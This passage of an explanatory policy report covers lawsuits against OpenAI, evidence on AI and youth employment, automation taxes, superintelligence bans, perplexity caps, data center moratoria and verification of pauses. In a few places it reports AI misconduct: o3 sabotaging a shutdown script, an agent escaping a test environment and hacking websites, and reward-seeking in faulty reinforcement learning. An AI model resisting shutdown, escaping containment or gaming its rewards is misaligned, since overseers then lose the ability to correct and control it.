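OpenAI's complaint is weaker than it sounds, because the GDPR's limits on fines take account of a company's worldwide revenue, and an American developer with few Italian customers can still use many Italians' data. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Three years after the block, the Garante had secured changes to the product, but its findings on training had not led to a lasting fine.

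The case also became harder for Italy to pursue alone after OpenAI set up its European headquarters in Dublin in 2024, which made Ireland's regulator responsible for leading most later cases against the company. This arrangement spares companies 27 separate investigations, but it leaves one busy office supervising many of the world's largest technology companies.

### Florida's request to stop new models

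James Uthmeier, Florida's Republican attorney general, has gone further than any of these regulators by asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless it has independent safeguards. He filed the motion on September 28 in the Highlands County circuit court, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

The motion is part of a lawsuit from June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the state's ban on deceptive, unfair and unconscionable business practices. It alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it gave false or dangerous answers, and that it collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. There are also claims of negligence and defective design. The fine can be up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The complaint puts the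 number of Floridian users under 13 in the tens of thousands, so if a court counted 20,000 of them as one violation each:

20,000 × $10,000 = $200 million

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the suit's references to the federal children's privacy law made it a federal matter. The state had explicitly said it was making no federal claim. The judge agreed with the state in September and returned the case to Highlands County, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

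By then Uthmeier had new evidence. In his motion, he cites the break-in at Hugging Face, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian health department site. He also asks the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Its most ingenious argument is that OpenAI's leaders, by publicly calling for limits on AI, "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But someone can support a rule for every developer without wanting to be the only one it binds. OpenAI made roughly that point in a reply quoted in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), saying it wanted policies for the whole industry.

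The request to halt development is the weakest part of the case. Florida's statute covers "trade or commerce," defined as activities such as advertising, offering and distributing, and OpenAI doesn't advertise or distribute a model while training it. A Florida judge may also hesitate to control research in California. The state could answer that OpenAI improves its models with Floridians' conversations, so training is part of the service. That argument might justify an order about those conversations, but it is a weak basis for stopping all new models.

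The proposed remedy, a halt to development, also doesn't match the harm in the lawsuit. A judge can order OpenAI to stop calling ChatGPT safe or to check users' ages, and both orders would follow directly from the complaint. A halt would also address dangers that don't involve misleading customers, such as an agent hacking a website during a test. To order one, the judge would have to decide which safeguards are good enough and who is independent enough to check them, questions that Congress and three state legislatures have struggled with.

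OpenAI has other defenses. In three private lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it has argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accept the first argument, Florida's defective-design claim could fail, but its advertising claims would not be affected. Uthmeier's office is conducting a separate criminal investigation into the shooting.

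Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks government action on technology, still listed the motion as undecided in mid-November.

### Whether these cases slow development

American consumer protection cases have mostly changed products after people were hurt or misled. Investigators have little basis for a case until a company sells a product or makes a public claim, and Everalbum's customers waited two years for a remedy. A developer can release several models in that time. The cases may still deter other companies, since one that knows the FTC can read its internal incident reports has a reason to advertise more carefully. But it could comply by promising less, without making its models safer.

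The threat of a court order could restrain developers more than the order itself. A developer might postpone a training run if it thought a judge would make it delete the resulting model. Florida's motion is not yet evidence of this effect, because OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models before Uthmeier filed it.

European privacy regulators have come closer to slowing development because they can act on the training data. In June 2024, Ireland's regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta agreed. Meta began the training in May 2025, after giving people more notice and an easier way to object. A German court refused to stop it. The eleven-month delay affected only one source of data, and Meta released several new models in the meantime.

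## Measures on job loss

Replacing a clerk with software is usually legal, so the fraud and privacy rules don't help the clerk. Officials have mostly proposed counting the lost jobs, supporting the workers who lose them, or making the software more expensive. The best evidence so far suggests that the problem is companies hiring fewer young people, but most of these proposals assume that AI causes layoffs.

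### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American figures come from ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its payroll records to track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over.

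ChatGPT came out in November 2022. From then until June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, while layoffs and resignations did not increase. The gap appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them.

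Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, so something else that hurts graduates could produce the same pattern. In a longer sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for education reduced the difference to 9 points, and further adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8, which is small enough to be due to chance. If AI does the most damage to graduate jobs, these adjustments may also remove some of its real effect. But *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar pattern around earlier recessions, long before chatbots.

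The best evidence against blaming AI for job losses comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had fared almost exactly like those who did not, and the data rule out an average effect above 2% on earnings or hours. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

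That result is hard to reconcile with the simple story that a firm buys a chatbot and stops hiring juniors. However, the Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. The comparison would also miss harm to non-adopters, such as a marketing agency that loses clients who now write their own advertisements with a chatbot.

### Graduates, totals and call centers

Studies of new graduates differ in their findings. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates with the majors most exposed to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when it included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. These findings can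 both be true, because a graduate who hoped to be an analyst but works in a shop is not unemployed. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an economy-wide estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict. The researchers who made the estimate acknowledge that a trend line can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom. In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found no detectable effect of early AI use on whether workers reported losing tasks to technology.

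Findings of "no clear effect" are also weaker than they sound. American workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) examines whether existing studies could detect the effect if employers cut jobs to match every hour saved. It recalculates two prominent comparisons, and under its main assumptions neither could rule out even that extreme case. The studies are evidence against mass displacement, but not against a small loss that could grow as people use AI more.

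One would expect call centers to lose jobs early. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such declines in the 70 quarters since 2009. Other office work kept growing in middle-income countries, so a general slump is an unlikely cause. The timing fits AI chatbots, but also cost-cutting or better self-service websites, and Revelio Labs does not compare call centers with and without AI. In August, however, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call center employment was still growing fast.

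### Asking employers to report

U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft bill, abbreviated "TRUMP AMERICA AI," would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their workforce. The labor secretary would have 180 days to decide which private companies must also report.

Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an employer would have to tell the Labor Department how many people it had:

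- laid off, or contractors it had dropped, because AI took over their work
- hired because of AI
- decided not to replace because of AI
- retrained because of AI

The department would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation. Anyone could sue to enforce the duty, but the penalty would go to the Treasury. Mark Warner and Josh Hawley's AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from November 2025, would create much the same system of quarterly reports to the Labor Department.

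Larger employers in New York must give the state 90 days' notice of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the state has asked on the notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason. Bloomberg reported that by early 2026 about 160 companies had filed notices and none had answered yes. They included Amazon, whose chief executive had told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink its corporate workforce.

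Nationally, employers cut nearly 90,000 jobs because of AI between January and late June 2026, according to WPXI's *Companies that eliminated positions because of AI now looking to rehire employees* (2026). That is about 1% of all American layoffs in a typical half-year. It is still well above zero, and the difference probably reflects the audience, since an executive who credits AI for job cuts may impress investors but invites trouble by doing so on a government form. Some of the employers WPXI described were already trying to rehire, so they may have overestimated what AI could do.

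Blackburn's draft has a penalty, but enforcing it would require proving why a company laid people off. The phrase "in whole or in part" is also a problem, because a company that cuts 1,000 jobs mainly because of falling sales and slightly because of AI would have to report all 1,000.

The draft would also miss much of the decline in hiring, because it covers an unfilled job only if somebody held it during the quarter and the company has decided not to fill it. If an analyst leaves in March and the company decides in June not to replace her, the job might appear in neither quarter's report. A new junior position that the company would have created if not for AI would never appear.

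Statisticians could learn more by asking workers how many hours they use AI and comparing the answers with payroll records, since neither source depends on an employer's explanation of its motives. Meng and Chen recommend collecting data on hours of AI use by occupation for this reason. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, had a workforce title with sections on AI questions in federal surveys and on layoff notices, but the FRONTIER Act omits that title.

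None of these reporting rules would restrain model development. They might make an employer hesitate before replacing people, but their main use is to help legislators decide whether stronger measures are necessary.

### Retraining and income support

The same workforce title included scholarships, community college centers and forecasts for occupations sensitive to AI. It also had a section on studying a "Rapid Artificial Intelligence Adjustment Assistance Program" for people who lose their jobs. Warner's proposed retraining fund would go further by paying for training.

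Congress has tried this approach with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and longer unemployment benefits for workers who lost jobs to imports. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared applicants who happened to get lenient or strict investigators. He found that those who got into the program earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. A separate large federal experiment with general training funds found little effect on earnings, while randomized trials of courses for particular jobs, designed with employers, found gains of 12% to 34%. Some of those courses were in IT support, which Humlum and Vestergaard class as highly exposed to AI.

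Another option is wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference when they take a worse-paid job. Under the trade program, workers over 50 with modest pay could get half the difference for two years, up to $10,000 in total. Someone who went from $48,000 to $36,000 would have received:

0.5 × ($48,000 − $36,000) = $6,000 in the first year, and $4,000 in the second because of the limit

This would suit people like the call center workers Revelio Labs followed. Half of them moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

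All these programs help only people who have lost a job. A 23-year-old who never gets a first job has no old wage to insure and usually can't claim unemployment benefits, which require past earnings. Cash payments could reach such people, but they are expensive and don't provide work experience. Paying $1,000 a month to 1.5 million people, the number of missing white-collar jobs in the estimate above, would cost $18 billion a year. In an American trial that paid 1,000 people that amount for three years, recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group.

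Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the government to aim for full employment instead, Irwin and Brown report. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This suits a shortage of hiring better, although an accounting graduate may not want to be a caregiver, and governments are not always good at creating useful jobs.

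Retraining and income support address the consequences of job loss but do not restrict developers or their customers. Taxpayers bear the cost unless Congress also taxes the companies that gain.

### Taxing automation

Some proposals would tax companies that replace workers, and others would tax AI companies' revenue. Bernie Sanders's October 2025 staff report called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in May 2025 that governments might take perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. Congress has passed neither proposal.

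Suppose a company can pay a clerk $50,000 a year, plus $3,825 in payroll tax and $6,175 in benefits, for a total of $60,000. Or it can pay $45,000 for a software subscription that does the same work and another $10,000 for someone to check the results. For the table, suppose also that the developer passes the whole tax on to its customer.

| Situation | Clerk | Software and checking | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
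| No new tax | $60,000 | $55,000 | Software |
| 3% tax on AI revenue | $60,000 | $56,350 | Software |
| 20% tax on AI revenue | $60,000 | $64,000 | Clerk |
| 20% tax, after the subscription price halves | $60,000 | $37,000 | Software |
| 3% tax, and no payroll tax for the employer | $56,175 | $56,350 | Clerk, barely |

The break-even tax rate is the $5,000 saving divided by the $45,000 subscription, or about 11%. A tax as low as Amodei's would raise money without changing the company's decision. A much higher tax would save the job only until software became cheaper, and the clerk might still lose it because the company could send the work to a cheaper country instead.

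Amodei's tax would not raise much compared with the possible need. Applied to Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, it would bring in:

0.03 × $17 billion = $510 million, or about $2 billion a year

That is a ninth of the cost of the cash payments above, though other developers would pay too. Either tax would mainly slow the use of AI. It would slow development only if it cut developers' expected profits enough to discourage investment, and a 3% tax probably would not do that.

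Many economists object that taxing the tools businesses use makes the whole country poorer, and would rather let companies produce as efficiently as they can and then tax their profits. A tax on AI revenue also falls as heavily on a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses as on a bank that uses it to replace clerks, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment where AI mostly assists people. A tax only on AI that replaces workers would avoid this, but officials would have to decide which software had replaced which workers. New York's experience suggests that few companies would volunteer that information, especially if they would be taxed for it.

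Supporters of a tax on automation can reply that American tax law already favors machines. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective tax rate was at least 25% on labor and about 5% on equipment and software. Reducing payroll taxes would narrow that gap without anyone having to define automation. It would also be very expensive, because the government would lose revenue on every worker, including the great majority whose jobs are safe.

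A broader objection is that earlier technologies eventually created more work than they destroyed. Humlum and Vestergaard found early signs of this in Denmark, where 8% to 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot wrote. But the new work may come too late for someone who is 23 now. The economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded that a tax on robots can make sense while workers who trained for the old jobs are still in the labor force, and should end when those workers retire.

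Because the evidence is uncertain, Congress could pass such a tax now and have it take effect only if young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI fell below a set level. The trigger would have to be based on payroll or survey data, because companies could avoid the tax if it depended on their own accounts of why they had stopped hiring.

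## Bans, pauses and limits on capability

A tax on automation lets developers build any model they can pay for, but other proposals would stop some development outright. They would ban a kind of AI, pause development, cap how capable models may become, or cut off the supply of computing power. Defining what is prohibited is often the hardest part, because a law that can send people to prison must specify beforehand what they may not build.

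### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill on September 23, 2026 that would ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines this as any AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

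The bill also outlaws systems with certain precursor traits, meaning dangerous abilities that might come before superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes one example from Sanders's office, "subverting shutdown commands."

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would only pause other advanced AI, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. A licensing system would then require developers to get federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act for defying an emergency order.

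A November article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, argued that the bill would outlaw existing systems. Whether it would depends on which humans those systems are compared with. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023, and current models translate, write software and solve university mathematics problems better than most adults. Several products on sale today arguably match an average person across a broad range of tasks. Most of them probably don't match the best people in every field, although AI is already producing major new results in mathematics. The Associated Press described the banned systems as ones that exceed human ability, omitting the words "match or," which could determine whether human-level AI is legal.

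A ban on AI that can subvert a shutdown is also hard to apply. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous behavior, gave OpenAI's o3 some math problems, warned it that a script would shut down its computer, and told it to allow this. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the script. The ban would therefore have covered o3, which millions of people could use. It would also cover almost any AI agent with administrator rights on its own computer, so a customer could create an illegal system by changing a setting.

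These problems matter more for the permanent ban than for the pause. The new department could approve a model that the pause had delayed, but it presumably couldn't approve one that fits the definition of superintelligence. If a court read that definition broadly, ordinary chatbots would be permanently illegal.

The sponsors defend the bill mainly by its purpose. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes the target as "machines humans cannot control," and Sanders told the Associated Press that a system smarter than people could act independently of them. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, endorsed the bill because he thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe. If the danger is that great, a limit set too early does less harm than one set too late. That justifies a strict law, but the law still needs to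 be clear. A ban on systems that their operators cannot reliably shut down in a specified test would fit the stated purpose better than a ban defined by comparison with human intelligence.

### Banning AI that builds better AI

In November Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still. A developer could sell a very capable model to hospitals and banks as long as it didn't use the model to create a successor. The ban would preserve most of AI's benefits while targeting the process that might make progress too fast for anyone to supervise.

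AI already writes much of the code at the leading AI companies, generates training data, runs experiments and grades other models' answers. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would outlaw tools that programmers use every day. A ban only on research with no human involved would be easy to evade, because a company could have an employee click "approve" on each new experiment. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to avoid self-improvement "without human oversight," which leaves open how much oversight is enough.

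Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed that developers wait after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days on its own, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

Take a developer that needs 180 days to build each generation of models with the help of the one before. If it did nothing during a 90-day wait, each generation would take 270 days:

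1,080 days ÷ 180 = 6 generations in about three years

1,080 days ÷ 270 = 4 generations

The real delay would be shorter than the waiting period because the developer could keep working with its older model. An inspector can check the number of days more easily than whether a person was truly in charge. The law would still have to define when training ends, or a developer could avoid the wait by never declaring a model finished.

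### A ceiling on perplexity

A government could also limit how capable models may become, whatever their developers use them for. It would then need a measure of capability, such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models.

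A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50% has an error of 0.69, and a confident correct prediction has an error near zero. The average error over a large text is the model's loss, and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

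perplexity = e^(average error per token)

An average error of 1.0 gives a perplexity of 2.72, and 0.9 gives 2.46. A perplexity of 2.46 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.46 equally likely tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, which are average errors. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, a perplexity of about 2. The company measured all this on its own internal source code, as Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, explains.

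Under one proposal, developers would agree on common limits, measured by perplexity and other metrics. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a specific milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on November 30, writing that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They did not propose a first limit, an outside checker or a penalty (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

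So far this is only one company's proposal to its competitors, but a government could adopt it. Congress could write a limit into a statute, or the White House could ask for one under the September accord, which Altman has linked to the idea. A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a compute threshold because it measures the result of training, and so accounts for better methods. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports figures from Anthropic showing that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's law and the FRONTIER Act would not cover most of those models. A developer can also track the loss during a training run and stop when it reaches the limit.

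### What a perplexity limit would miss

Kaplan replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss figures and supported sharing such data, but had three objections to using loss as a limit.

Loss reflects only pre-training, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The last column shows how a hypothetical rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would apply.

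| Model | Loss | Capability score | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Legal |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Legal |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Legal |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Illegal |

The limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pre-training despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

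Kaplan also thinks developers could easily manipulate the number by training in a way that makes the loss look worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite if one appears in the test, though it could still be highly capable. An auditor would notice this but might miss subtler manipulation.

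The last objection is that a cap on pre-training would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a model may learn to pursue rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might prefer a limit that suits its own methods, but the table uses OpenAI's loss figures, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pre-training.

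Kaplan would add three other measurements: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much it speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Companies would find this system harder to game, but it would also be much harder to write into law, because officials would have to decide what to do when the measurements conflicted.

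Larsen and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. They expect a perplexity limit to help somewhat, but worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then make up much of the lost time in one jump when the limit ended. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. The limit might not prevent AI self-improvement, because reinforcement learning on existing pre-trained models may be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

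A lesser concern is that each company measures loss on different text, so the figures currently can't be compared. An outside body could solve this by keeping a secret test set and running every developer's model on it. The Commerce Department's testing center could probably do that in the United States.

Companies have shown that short pauses are possible. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped a test environment, at what it called "a real competitive cost". In February, Anthropic dropped its formal promise to pause, but in late November it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and it moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining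 to January*). No law required either pause, and none prevents the companies from resuming.

### Data center moratoria

A limit on computing power avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. Sanders's moratorium bill, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed protective laws. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, champions it in the House.

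Officials can see a building site, and a developer can't hide one by adjusting a test. But a moratorium leaves existing data centers running, and the leading companies already have far more hardware than one large training run requires. An H100 chip at half its peak speed performs about 5 × 10^14 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would need:

10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 26,000 chips

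That is about 1.5% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. A company could also take over capacity from less profitable uses. The moratorium would limit how much training runs could grow and how many customers the companies could serve, but it wouldn't stop them from training new models.

The ban on upgrades is as important as the ban on construction. If a data center replaced its chips with ones that did three times as much work for the same electricity, it would triple its capacity without a new building.

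When a government restricts data centers, developers can also build them elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving most new data centers in 2019 because of their demand for power and land, and began to allow a limited number again in 2022. Developers meanwhile built heavily in Johor, across the border in Malaysia. A county or state that blocks a data center can expect it to be built somewhere else, though the block may still protect the local water supply or electricity prices. A nationwide U.S. ban would be harder to avoid, but American companies could build in Canada or the Gulf states.

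To prevent this, Sanders's bill would bar exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. This export ban might restrain development more than the moratorium, because American companies design most of the leading chips and American export rules can cover chips made in Taiwan. It would also hurt allies that have done nothing wrong and give Chinese chipmakers new customers.

The moratorium may work best as leverage. The companies want to build quickly but could not until Congress acted, so they would have a strong reason to accept safety laws they might otherwise fight.

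### Constitutional and administrative limits

Congress probably has the power to ban a kind of AI. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress's power over interstate commerce let it forbid people to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use. Training a model for sale to customers across the country falls more clearly within that power. A president acting alone has much weaker authority because no current statute sets up an approval system for AI models.

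Free speech is a bigger obstacle, particularly for rules that require permission before a release. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system for approving films because it didn't guarantee a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court recognized computer source code as protected speech.

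Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to model weights. Nobody can read a file of a trillion numbers, and most of what a model does for customers looks more like a service than speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech. The free speech argument is strongest for researchers who publish weights and code for others to study, and weakest for a company that keeps its model private and sells access to it. Congress could reduce the legal risk in both cases by giving officials a short deadline to decide applications and letting applicants go to court immediately.

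The Constitution's due process guarantee also requires criminal laws to be clear enough for ordinary people to follow. An engineer facing 20 years in prison could reasonably argue that nobody could have known that a new model "matched" human performance. A numerical limit, even a crude one, would be easier to defend.

Sanders and Casar's plan would keep development paused while a new Department of Artificial Intelligence set up and wrote its rules. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its parts had joined by the following March, but those were existing agencies. The AI department would have to hire experts whom the companies pay far more, then propose rules, take comments and defend the results in court. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, so vague wording in the bill would invite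 lawsuits. The temporary pause could easily last two or three years, and a president who disliked AI companies could prolong it by writing no rules.

Some officials might prefer to keep dangerous discoveries secret rather than stop the research. Under the executive order that governs classification, they can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, so the order usually doesn't cover discoveries that a company makes with its own money.

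The Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order lasted about six months, until other publications printed similar information and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court never decided whether the law was constitutional. A similar law for AI would cover a much wider field, since a method for training models more efficiently is useful to hospitals as well as armies.

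The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret. In 1978 the National Security Agency had a secrecy order placed on a Wisconsin professor's encryption device, but officials withdrew it within months after protests. Cryptographers and the agency then tried a voluntary system in which the agency reviewed papers before publication. In 2026 the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, a request that resembles voluntary review more than classification.

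### Verifying a pause abroad

Even a perfectly drafted American ban would bind only people and companies within reach of American law. Americans would fear that China was catching up in secret, and China's leaders would fear the same of the United States. A 2023 open letter, which Sanders's moratorium bill quotes, asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors, but none of the leading laboratories paused.

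Sanders wants governments to treat superintelligence much like nuclear weapons. International inspectors check uranium by weighing and sealing it, and few people have an innocent reason to enrich it to bomb grade. A data center is harder to judge because the same chips can be switched within hours from answering customers' questions to training a model.

The training run of 10^26 operations described above would draw about 36 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling. A satellite can spot a data center that large and perhaps its waste heat, but many ordinary data centers use as much power. A cheater could also divide the work among several sites. This is especially true of reinforcement learning, because separate groups of chips can generate most of the attempts with little communication. If companies now build frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the sites to look for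 are even smaller.

Researchers have therefore proposed checks on the chips themselves. One method would prove a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and only that chip can give the right answer. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds:

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometers at most

That is enough to show that a chip sold to a company in Texas isn't in Beijing, but not what the chip is doing.

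In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers are obeying limits on training. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce training records that explained them. The inspectors could then repeat a small part of the training to check the records.

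The sample can be small. Suppose a country has 2 million chips and secretly uses 26,000 of them, or 1.3%, for a forbidden run. The chance that a random check of 300 chips includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.987^300 ≈ 98%

This works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for five such runs at once, and none of the chips would be on the inspectors' list. China also makes its own chips, which it would have to declare. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as factory production records, electricity use and protected ways for employees to report cheating.

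In an agreement between two governments, a complete pause on large training runs would be easier to verify than a ceiling on capability, because any large run would be a violation. To enforce a ceiling such as a perplexity limit, inspectors would have to test the model itself, and neither government is likely to give the other's experts access to the weights of its best models. Inspectors could instead use a sealed computer that both sides had examined and that reports only whether the model passed, but engineers would first have to build one that neither side believed the other could tamper with.

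The United States and China could start by declaring their largest AI data centers and letting inspectors count the chips. Neither would have to reveal a model, and each would learn whether the other's declarations were honest before having to rely on them for a pause.
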